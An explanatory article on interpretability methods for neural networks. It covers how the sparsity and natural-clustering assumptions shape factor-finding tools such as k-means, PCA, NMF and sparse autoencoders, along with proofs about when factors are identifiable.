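# Sparsity and Natural Clustering as Assumptions in Explaining Neural Networks by Shared Factors

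## Shared factors, sparsity and natural clustering

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. In an image classifier, the output is a label from a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "car". Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, but the numbers that the trained network computes have no names. Explaining a network by shared factors means describing those numbers as combinations of properties from a set that recurs across many inputs.

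An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for one input. Networks that handle images in patches, or text in tokens (words or pieces of words), compute a separate activation for each patch or token. ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, divides a picture into 196 patches and computes 768 numbers for each, so each patch becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons.

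Cars, buses and bicycles look quite different as wholes, but they all have wheels. A network that classifies them could learn a separate wheel detector for each class, or one detector for all three. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found wheel detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 and traced how the network combines wheels and windows to detect a car. In this example, "wheel" is a factor, a proposed underlying property that accounts for part of many activations. Much of the literature calls factors "features" or "concepts".

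A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single factor. Olah and colleagues also describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no visible property in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are one reason researchers look for factors in directions instead.

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the wheel case. They took a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and sorted its patch activations into groups that help predict whether the network will classify an image as a school bus. One group consisted mainly of wheels. It appeared in 78% of images of other road vehicles and in under 1% of random images that the network did not classify as school buses. Wheels on different vehicles evidently produce similar activations,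 as expected of a shared factor, but similarity alone does not show whether the network's classification depends on that factor.

There is no agreed test for what counts as a factor. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, calls the answer "not obvious" and suggests that factors might be the things one could change separately, as one can change the lighting of a scene without changing the shapes in it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions of "feature" and decline to commit to any.

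### Two items on a list of ten

The assumptions of sparsity and natural clustering are older than the current tools for explaining neural networks. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, listed ten general priors, which are assumptions about the world that a learning system can use before it starts any particular task. Bengio's 2013 paper repeats the list as aids for separating the factors behind data. One item, "shared factors across tasks", is the assumption that the factors that explain one task also help to explain others. For example, learning about wheels from cars should make it easier to learn about bicycles. Sparsity and natural clustering are separate items on the list, and neither follows from shared factors.

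Sparsity is the assumption that for any one observation "only a small fraction of the possible factors are relevant". A picture of a bicycle may involve wheels, spokes and tarmac, but none of the thousands of properties that matter for mushrooms or violins. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final. The headline involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a decisive win, a tiny part of everything a text might be about. Bengio and colleagues also allow a looser reading, in which most features barely change when the input changes a little. Work on explaining networks mostly uses the strict reading and counts the nonzero factors.

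Natural clustering is about categories. Bengio and colleagues assume that different classes lie on separate manifolds, a manifold being a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If a camera circles a bus, the pictures trace a path through the space of possible images, and small steps along the path leave the label "bus" unchanged. Between classes the situation is different. Let x₀ be a photograph of a bus and x₁ one of a bicycle, and follow the straight line

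(1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

Halfway along a straight line between two images of different classes, the image is a double exposure, which real photographs rarely resemble. Under the natural clustering prior, such a line generally crosses a low-density region, and the distributions P(X | Y = i) of inputs X for the different classes i overlap little.

The qualifiers in that wording ("in general", "tend to") allow for exceptions. Also, a gap between two examples does not by itself mark a boundary between classes. Averaging two photographs of buses gives a double exposure too, because a manifold can be curved and because one class can contain several clusters, as *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) assumes.

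The two assumptions are compatible, but they suggest different descriptions of an input. If clusters are the only structure in the data, the shortest description of an input is the name of its cluster. Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means return this as a list of zeros with a single one in it. Bengio and colleagues point out that telling N regions of the input space apart this way takes on the order of N parameters, because each region needs its own. If several factors can be active at once, the number of regions a code can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of active factors. Twenty yes-or-no factors allow about a million combinations. Such a code needs fewer parameters because it reuses them, so the parameters for "wheel" serve inputs that are far apart in the input space.

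Shared factors are therefore more compatible with sparsity than with clustering. Cars and bicycles could form two separate clusters without sharing any factors. Clustering leads to shared factors only with a further assumption, for example that the same inputs can be clustered in several ways at once, which Bengio and colleagues call multi-clustering.

### Linear representation and superposition

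Bengio's statement of sparsity does not specify how a network would store its factors. The most popular proposal is the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is a sum of directions, one for each active factor, each multiplied by the strength of that factor. For example, the activation for a patch of a bicycle might be 0.9 times the wheel direction plus 0.4 times the spoke direction. Only the step from factors to activation is linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that recognising a wheel from pixels is almost certainly nonlinear.

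Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, observe that formal definitions have been rare and supply one. Write x for an activation of m numbers, D for a dictionary of p vectors of length one (its atoms D₁, …, D_p), and z for the code, the list of coefficients saying how much of each atom to use. The activation satisfies the hypothesis if x = Dz and

- there are many more atoms than dimensions (p ≫ m);
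- the atoms are nearly orthogonal, meaning that |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different atoms and some small ε;
- only a few coefficients are non-zero, at most k of them, with k ≪ p.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use the same conditions for vision models in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, but require only that Dz approximate the activation. They also note that the hypothesis covers one activation at a time. It has no bearing on whether neighbouring patches should share factors.

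The conditions depend on one another. A space of m dimensions has room for only m exactly orthogonal directions. Once a small overlap ε is acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with m. The price shows up when one tries to read a factor back out. Multiplying the activation by atom i gives

Dᵢ · x = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ (Dᵢ · Dⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The sum is interference from the other active factors. Suppose that no coefficient is larger than 1 and no overlap is larger than 0.05. Five other active factors can then shift the reading by at most 0.25, so a strong "wheel" is still detectable. A hundred can shift it by up to 5, which could make the reading useless. The interference stays tolerable when few factors are active, and nonlinear functions in the network can filter out some of what remains.

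In superposition, a layer represents more factors than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a neuron is a single axis of the space, and with so many directions, several unrelated ones will have some component along that axis.

Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis are better kept apart, though some papers, including *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), treat them as the same idea. A layer with 100 dimensions and 50 factors could be perfectly linear without superposition, and it would fail the definition above only because that definition requires superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes between an activation being a sum of directions and a linear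 readout being able to recover the factors from it. In its example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a readout at right angles to "happy" still recovers "cat" exactly, and vice versa.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 2 in 2022. A substantial share of the work they classified uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a sparse code. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every factor is a direction, has counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some factors are directions, is close to unfalsifiable, because anyone can say after a failed case that the hypothesis didn't cover that factor.

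Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, factor and dataset for every claim. In one of their examples, researchers trained linear readouts on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The readouts distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers trained them to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. Whether the board appeared to be linearly represented therefore depended on which factor the researchers tested.

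### Data, network and explanation

The sparsity assumption, that only a few factors matter at a time, can be a claim about the world's data, about a trained network's activations, or about how an explanation should look for people to be able to read it. Natural clustering can be understood in the same three ways. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

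Bengio's priors are claims about data. For example, most photographs contain no wheels, whether or not anyone has trained a classifier. Sparsity is not guaranteed in every domain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) contrast language, where a concept like "serendipitous" seldom appears, with chess, where a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

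Structure in a network's activations, such as clustering, may arise for reasons unrelated to the data, or come from the data without the network using it. Training an image classifier on labels rewards it for separating the classes, so gaps between classes near its output are weak evidence of gaps between the original images. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a network that treats its two input numbers as unrelated, even though each pair falls on some complicated curve. Anyone who studies the network's activations will find the curve and may think it important, though none of the network's computations depend on it.

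Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each atom, and they scored how well the description predicted where the atom was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. A random network has learned nothing, so a readable atom is not by itself evidence of learning. However, atoms from random networks tended to respond to one particular token, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores may be similar because text is already sparse and a random network largely preserves that sparsity, but Heap and colleagues leave this question open.

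Finding a factor in the activations also does not show that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A linear readout can show that the network has formed a representation, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters the factor inside the network and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

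Tredowicz and colleagues want factors that people can recognise from case to case, and a rule for combining them that is simple enough to learn. Their explanation of "school bus" is a scorecard. Each group of patches earns points if it covers enough of the image, and an image with at least 5 points is classed as a school bus. One bus earns 14, while an ambulance earns 2, for its wheels. Across twenty random classes, such cards matched the network's decisions 98.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but most of the images to be rejected were easy to tell apart from the target class. Against the five classes that the network treats as most similar, agreement fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles. The authors do not claim to have found the network's causal mechanism. They keep the cards short because people need short rules, which is a good reason but not evidence of how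 many factors the network uses.

Preferring the shorter description can even lead to the wrong factors. In Apollo Research's example, the objects are red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Suppose that later layers of the network use colour and shape separately. Describing an object by its colour and shape takes two active atoms, while a dictionary with one atom for each kind of object needs only one active atom. A method that rewards sparsity will therefore produce an atom for "red square" instead of separate atoms for "red" and "square", and miss the factors that the objects share.

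Meeting the formal conditions does not reliably make atoms interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that, in the vision models it examines, measures of how well atoms match human concepts did not correlate with reconstruction error or with how close the atoms were to orthogonal.

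## Factor models and the assumption each one makes

To find candidate factors, researchers usually learn a dictionary and judge it by how well its atoms rebuild the activations. With x for an activation, D for the dictionary and z for the code, as before, the common methods all look for the dictionary and codes that minimise

Σ ‖x − Dz‖², summed over the activations,

which is the total squared error of the reconstructions.

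This problem alone has too many solutions. For any invertible matrix M, Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z), so the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z gives exactly the same reconstruction. If there are as many atoms as neurons, using the neurons themselves as atoms gives zero error. A method must therefore also constrain the code or the dictionary, and that constraint contains its assumption about what factors are like.

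Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main tools of the time for finding concepts in image classifiers were all versions of this problem. ACE used k-means clustering, ICE and CRAFT used non-negative matrix factorisation, and some researchers used principal component analysis. Fel and colleagues listed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a fourth version.

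To compare them, suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the image contains wheels and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for windows. Four kinds of image are equally likely: trees (0,0), bicycles (1,0), houses (0,1) and buses (1,1). The true factors are "wheel" and "window", so it's easy to check what each method returns.

### Clusters, axes and parts

A k-means code contains a single 1, so the reconstruction is one atom. The best choice for that atom is the centroid, the average of the activations in its cluster. To rebuild the four points exactly, k-means needs four centroids, one each for trees, bicycles, houses and buses. The bicycle and bus centroids each contain a wheel component, but no atom stands for "wheel", and nothing in the code connects the two centroids.

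One advantage of the restriction is that a centroid usually lies close to some real activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a related distinction between concepts as points and concepts as directions. If concepts are points, reconstructions are weighted averages of atoms and stay within a bounded region. If they are directions, coefficients can grow without limit, so reconstructions fill a cone.

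Principal component analysis (PCA) requires atoms of length one at right angles to each other and puts no limit on the coefficients, so the codes are usually dense. After subtracting the average activation, it takes the direction of greatest variance as its first atom, the direction of greatest remaining variance as its second, and so on. No other dictionary with the same number of atoms gives a lower squared error. But in the example, every direction through the average (0.5, 0.5) has the same variance of 0.25, so PCA can return "wheel plus window" and "wheel minus window" just as well as "wheel" and "window".

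Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may miss features common to a whole class because it looks for variance. If every picture in the dog class shows a dog's head, for example, the head contributes little to the variance within the class. PCA can also produce negative values where the network's activations are never negative.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every number in the atoms and codes to be zero or more. Atoms can add to a reconstruction but never cancel each other, so they tend to represent parts of the input. With two atoms, NMF recovers the wheel and window axes in the example. The bicycle activation (1,0) has a zero in second place, and a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Any atom used to reconstruct it must therefore lie along the wheel axis, and by the same argument the house activation requires an atom along the window axis. This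 works because the data include wheels without windows and windows without wheels. If every image had some of both, many pairs of atoms could fit.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. Their results for the classifier ResNet50 were:

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
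| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in atoms between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance between real and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

NMF rebuilt the activations almost as well as PCA, and its atoms changed much less from one subset of images to another. The other two classifiers gave the same ranking for error, zeros and stability. Fel and colleagues recommended NMF as the best compromise, which seems fair on these measures, although PCA did slightly better on the last row. They did not measure the SAE.

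PCA's instability is a problem for interpreting its atoms, because a factor that depends on which photographs were sampled is a poor candidate for something the network has learned. Stability is weaker evidence that the network has learned a factor, since K-means was the most stable method but cannot represent a combination of factors.

The tools in this comparison also learn a separate dictionary for each class. Wheel atoms for "school bus" and "ambulance" would be two different vectors, and a researcher would have to compare them to find out whether the classes share a factor.

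### Why Gaussian factors have no fixed axes

Classical factor analysis starts from a story about how the data arose. Each activation is

x = μ + Dz + noise,

where μ is the average activation, the coefficients in z are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, and the noise is independent from one dimension to the next. In the classical version each dimension has its own noise variance. Bengio and colleagues give the simpler version with equal noise everywhere, which is a probabilistic form of PCA.

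Because everything in the model is Gaussian, its predictions about the data depend only on the mean and the covariance, which is DDᵀ plus the noise variances. Now rotate the factors with a rotation matrix R. The new dictionary is DR, and

(DR)(DR)ᵀ = DRRᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ.

The covariance is unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish D from DR. If "wheel" and "window" fit the activations, then two blends of them at a 45-degree angle fit equally well. Factor analysis can establish that some set of activations varies mainly within, say, twenty dimensions, but not which directions in that space are the factors. (Mixtures of factor analysers, which fit one such model per cluster, have the same freedom inside each cluster.)

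PCA chooses among rotations by a convention, ordering its axes by variance, but there is no particular reason for the network's factors to follow it. Interpreting individual axes requires an assumption that makes one set of axes more plausible than its rotations, and sparsity is one such assumption.

### The prior behind the L1 penalty

Sparse coding keeps the linear reconstruction but charges for the size of the code. It minimises

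‖x − Dz‖² + c‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and c sets the price. A direct charge for the number of non-zero coefficients, L0, would match the sparsity assumption better, but it is much harder to minimise. The atoms must have a fixed length. Otherwise one could double every atom, halve every coefficient and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

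The L1 penalty follows from a probabilistic model similar to factor analysis. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every dimension. Then, leaving out constants and the average activation,

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²).

Replace the Gaussian distribution of the coefficients with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails:

p(z) ∝ exp(−λ|z₁|) × exp(−λ|z₂|) × … × exp(−λ|z_p|).

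By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the product of these two expressions. The most probable code is the one with the smallest negative logarithm, and that is

‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + λ‖z‖₁.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sparse coding objective, with c = 2σ²λ.

The prior is a product of one term per factor, which means that the factors are independent. Under this prior, finding a wheel in a picture does not make a window or a spoke any more likely. The peak at zero means that each factor is usually absent or nearly so. Summing the penalty over tokens or image patches treats those as independent too, as *Priors in Time* (2025) and Mencattini and colleagues show.

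Mencattini and colleagues note that random draws from a prior of this type are never exactly sparse, though the most probable codes can be, so "usually zero" can only describe the latter. To see how the zeros arise, take a single atom and let a be its dot product with the activation. Minimising (a − z)² + c|z| over z gives z = 0 if a lies between −c/2 and c/2, and otherwise moves a towards zero by c/2. With c = 0.4, a value of 0.15 becomes 0 and a value of 1 becomes 0.8. The penalty removes weak values, as intended, but also shrinks strong ones.

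Spike-and-slab sparse coding, which Bengio and colleagues describe, uses a distribution in which factors can be exactly zero. An on–off variable determines whether a factor is present, and a second variable sets its strength. For codes that cannot be negative, the exponential distribution is the counterpart of the Laplace distribution. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the L1 version of the SAE from the exponential distribution, again with independent factors.

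Unlike a Gaussian prior, a Laplace prior distinguishes between axes. With atoms for "wheel" and "window", the four codes in the example are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and their average L1 norm is 1. Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees raises the average to about 1.06. So with two atoms, sparsity favours the true factors over this rotation.

Success with an L1 penalty is not evidence that real factors follow a Laplace distribution. Bengio and colleagues mention that other Bayesian interpretations are compatible with the same training criterion. The derivation shows which beliefs would justify the penalty, but researchers also use it without holding those beliefs.

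### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has to solve a new minimisation problem for every activation, which is expensive when there are billions of them. An SAE learns a shortcut. An encoder computes the code in one step and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and d are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets many of the coefficients to zero. Training adjusts the learned parameters together to minimise ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty on z.

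With this shortcut, the encoder may not find the best code. Mencattini and colleagues define the amortisation gap as how much higher the objective is at the encoder's code than at the best possible code for the same dictionary. In sparse coding, each atom's coefficient depends on the others. Suppose that "wheel" and "clock face" have similar atoms. Once "wheel" accounts for the activation, the solver can leave "clock face" at zero, even though its atom overlaps strongly with the activation. Bengio and colleagues call this explaining away, and add that ordinary autoencoders lack it. An SAE encoder has to approximate the same result with one fixed weighted sum per atom.

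The SAE is older than its use on language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, traces the L1 version to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and the TopK version to work by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, both of which trained on images directly. The main variants differ in how they produce zeros. Suppose that for one activation Wx + b comes to (3.0, 1.2, 0.3, −0.5):

| Variant | Rule | Resulting code |
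|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Replace negative values with zero | (3.0, 1.2, 0.3, 0) |
| TopK, with K = 1 | Keep the K largest values | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, with K = 1 and two activations | Keep the two largest values in the whole batch | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0), if the other activation has nothing above 1.2 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 1 | Keep values above a threshold learned for each atom | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |

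In the ReLU version, the L1 penalty trains the weights to give fewer and smaller coefficients, so this version understates strong factors. TopK needs no penalty, but it allows the same number of atoms for a blank patch of sky as for a crowded street. BatchTopK sets only the average number of atoms per input, so a complicated input can use more than a simple one.

JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used it for more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 language models, with a penalty on L0 itself. A slight change to a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active atoms, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Lieberum and colleagues used an approximate gradient instead. They think both TopK and JumpReLU have the advantage of separating more fully the decision about which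 atoms are active from the estimate of how strongly they are active.

These choices also affect which factors an SAE can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) looked at the region of activation space in which each atom is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, whether an atom is active also depends on the other atoms, so its region can be more complicated. Such regions suit concepts that differ in angle, and the fixed K suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

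Real concepts need not meet either condition. Hindupur and colleagues cite the days of the week, which form a circle and so need two dimensions, alongside concepts that need only one direction. They conclude that SAEs are not interchangeable and that no single design will be best everywhere. So a network may represent a concept even if a JumpReLU SAE finds no atom for it.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective instead. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a method that puts the atoms in a fixed order and adds up the reconstruction errors from several nested sets, such as the first 1,000 atoms, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each set must reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages general factors to come early in the order. The method is partly a response to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general atom with several narrower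 ones.

### When a combination is cheaper than its parts

So far sparsity has favoured "wheel" and "window". If the dictionary gains a third atom, (1,1)/√2, which has length one and points in the direction of the buses, then a bus needs only one atom instead of two, since √2 times the new atom rebuilds it exactly.

| | Tree | Bicycle | House | Bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 with two atoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
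| L0 with three atoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| L1 with two atoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 with three atoms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | about 0.85 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all four points without error, so a method that rewards sparsity prefers the one with a "bus" atom, as with "red square" in Apollo Research's example. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce these codes:

wheel = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

window = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

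bus = ReLU(√2(x₁ + x₂ − 1))

For a bus, x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so the first two coefficients are zero and the third is √2. The "wheel" atom is now active for bicycles and inactive for buses. A researcher who looked at the images that activate it would find no buses and might conclude that the network does not share a wheel factor between the two classes, even though in this example it does by construction.

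Wheels and windows are independent here, as the L1 prior assumes, but each is present half the time, so they are not sparse. The bus atom reduces average L0 by exactly the probability that both factors are present. If each factor occurred independently in 1% of images, the average would fall only from 0.02 to 0.0199. If they occurred in 1% of images but always together, it would fall by half. The incentive to merge factors is therefore large only when they are common or tend to appear together.

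Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove a more general version. Requiring each atom to match a single concept can never improve the best achievable combination of L0 and error, and may worsen it. In a simplified model with concepts at right angles and of equal strength, they also show that for any dictionary of single-concept atoms,

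average squared error + average L0 = average number of active concepts.

In the example, the right-hand side is 1. The "wheel" and "window" dictionary has an error of 0 and an L0 of 1, and dropping the window atom changes both to 0.5. With the bus atom, the sum of error and L0 is 0.75, which no dictionary of single-concept atoms can match. The three authors also trained a small SAE with three atoms on four concepts. Its atoms started close to single concepts and became mixtures as the error fell. Some mixing is unsurprising when there are fewer atoms than concepts. SAEs trained on real networks may also have fewer atoms than factors, since nobody knows how many factors there are.

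A Matryoshka objective would discourage the bus atom. If the first two atoms must also reconstruct every image by themselves, leaving both at zero for buses gives a squared error of 2 on a quarter of the images. Unless the sparsity penalty is large, this error outweighs the sparsity gained by using the bus atom.

A limited dictionary also discourages merging factors, because n yes-or-no factors need only n atoms but can produce up to 2ⁿ clusters. K-means needs one centroid per cluster to represent the data exactly, while an SAE can use its atoms for the factors and perhaps a few common combinations. A typical SAE dictionary may therefore contain both single-factor and combination atoms, and its sparsity score does not show which are which.

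### Reconstruction and use

None of these objectives depends on how the network uses an activation. A dictionary can therefore include factors that later layers don't use, such as the grass behind a St Bernard in an example from Fel and colleagues.

It can also leave out something the network relies on. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) and the final layer computes the score for a class as five times the second number. A single atom along the first axis reconstructs the activation as (10, 0). The squared error is 1, compared with the activation's squared length of 101, so the reconstruction looks about 99% complete even though the score has dropped from 5 to 0.

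Lieberum and colleagues saw something like this in language models. They replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The share of unexplained variance was roughly similar at the three places they tested in each layer, but predictions consistently worsened most when they replaced activations in the residual stream, the running total through which each layer passes information to later ones. They suspect that small errors matter more there because all later computation depends on it.

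*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the NMF objective to build the network's behaviour into the search for factors. The term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's predicted probabilities for the original activation and those for the reconstruction. This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ. Keeping it small limits how far the predictions can move, which a small reconstruction error does not do.

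They compared *FACE* with ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF without the extra term, on two image classifiers and three datasets. Starting only from images that the classifier ResNet-34 got right, they replaced the activations with reconstructions. With CRAFT, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40%, while *FACE* kept it at 100%. On ImageNet, reconstruction error and agreement with the original predictions ranked the three methods in opposite orders:

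| ResNet-34 on ImageNet | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence of predictions | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Deletion score | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |

*FACE* was trained to reduce the KL divergence, so its lead on that measure is expected, and the lead is small on this classifier. On the other classifier, MobileNetV2, the divergence was 0.400 with CRAFT and 0.221 with *FACE*. The deletion score is more informative. Bhusal and colleagues removed atoms from the reconstruction in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly accuracy dropped, where a faster drop gives a higher score. This is a real intervention, but it tests only the part of the network after the chosen layer, which here is the final classification step.

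For rabbits, the most important atom was "head" according to CRAFT and "fur (body)" according to *FACE*. Bhusal and colleagues think "fur (body)" is closer to what the classifier relies on. The average deletion scores give some support for that but don't settle it for this class. *FACE* also learns a separate dictionary for each class, has only been applied to convolutional networks, and hasn't been tested to see whether people understand its atoms.

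Another approach is to train a new classifier on the codes. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, did this with 3,000 NMF atoms shared across all ImageNet classes. Their classifier used about 21 atoms per image and reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network. A few shared factors per image are evidently almost enough for the task. But the new classifier was trained to be sparse, so its sparsity is not evidence about the original network. Without the mechanism that selects atoms for each image, the classifier used nearly all 3,000 and did slightly better, at 79.6%.

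Matching the network's predictions does not show which factors are right either. Both dictionaries for the wheels and windows rebuild every activation exactly, so both leave the predictions unchanged, with a KL divergence of zero. Choosing between them requires an intervention, such as changing the wheel component in bicycles and in buses and comparing the effects.

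## Proofs that clustering and sparsity make factors recoverable

Interventions are one way to choose between dictionaries that fit the activations equally well. Another is to assume enough about how the data arose that only one set of factors fits. Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from some stated ambiguity.

Suppose the true factor values for an input are z. If a proof establishes recovery up to a linear map, the activation is Az for some unknown invertible matrix A. Some weighted sum of neurons then gives the value of a factor such as "wheel", but the proof does not supply the weights. Recovery up to order and scale is much stronger, because each coordinate matches one factor and only that factor's identity and scale remain unknown.

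### What a classifier learns from clustered classes

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a particular kind of natural clustering is enough for recovery up to a linear map. They assume that:

- each class c has a vector v_c of length one in d dimensions, and all classes are equally common;
- the factor values z of an input also form a vector of length one, and within a class they follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, with p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · z);
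- an unknown continuous function turns z into the image, and no two values of z give the same image;
- the differences between class vectors span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes.

A larger κ means a class clusters more tightly around its vector. The network turns the image into an activation h(z) of d numbers, as many as there are factors, and a final linear layer gives class c the score w_c · h(z). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. According to the theorem, if training reaches the lowest cross-entropy that any continuous network could reach, h is linear.

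The core of the proof is short. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Now compare two classes, a and b. For the network, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their scores. For the data, Bayes' rule gives κ(v_a − v_b) · z, because the classes are equally common and the other terms cancel. So at the optimum

(w_a − w_b) · h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z

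for every pair of classes and every z. Each pair supplies one linear equation connecting the activation to the factors. With enough pairs the equations determine h(z) completely, and the solution is a fixed matrix times z. It doesn't matter how complicated the step from factors to image is, as long as the network can undo it.

Class labels contain so much information because the true probabilities are graded. One photograph of a bus might have a 2% chance of being a truck and another a 0.1% chance, and a network at the optimum has to represent that difference.

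The theorem does not identify individual factors. The von Mises–Fisher distribution depends only on v_c · z, so rotating the class vectors and the factors together has no observable effect. Factors for "wheel" and "window" therefore fit the data no better than two blends of them, as in Gaussian factor analysis.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained linear readouts on two ImageNet classifiers to predict properties that human annotators had marked in the images. Most of the readouts did significantly better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem but hardly tests it. Some properties, such as whether an image was darker or brighter than usual, could also be read from untrained networks or from the raw pixels. The theorem requires the class vectors to span the space, which ResNet50's cannot do, because the layer used has 2,048 numbers and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. Its readouts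 still did slightly better than those for ViT-B/16, which has 768 numbers.

### Tasks that need only a few factors

Going from a linear map to individual factors requires an assumption that treats some axes differently from others. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) make that assumption about tasks. Many tasks share one representation, and each predicts its labels from a weighted sum of factors in which most weights are zero. Unlike the sparsity behind SAEs, this would allow every image to contain every factor, as long as each task depended on only a few of them.

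Ordinary training has no preference for the true factors. If the learned representation is L times the true one, for an invertible matrix L, the predictor for each task can simply include L⁻¹, and its predictions stay the same. Limiting the number of coordinates that a predictor may use breaks the tie. Suppose a network has learned

u = wheel + window

v = wheel − window

instead of the factors themselves. A task that depends only on wheels now needs both coordinates, because wheel = (u + v)/2. With the true factors it needs one.

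Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this works in general. They look for a representation that gives the best predictions when the predictor for each task may use no more coordinates than the task has relevant factors. Under their assumptions, any such representation equals the true factors up to order and scale. Some of the assumptions ensure that the factors and tasks vary enough for recovery up to a linear map. Two others reduce the remaining ambiguity to order and scale, and the wheels and windows example illustrates what goes wrong without them.

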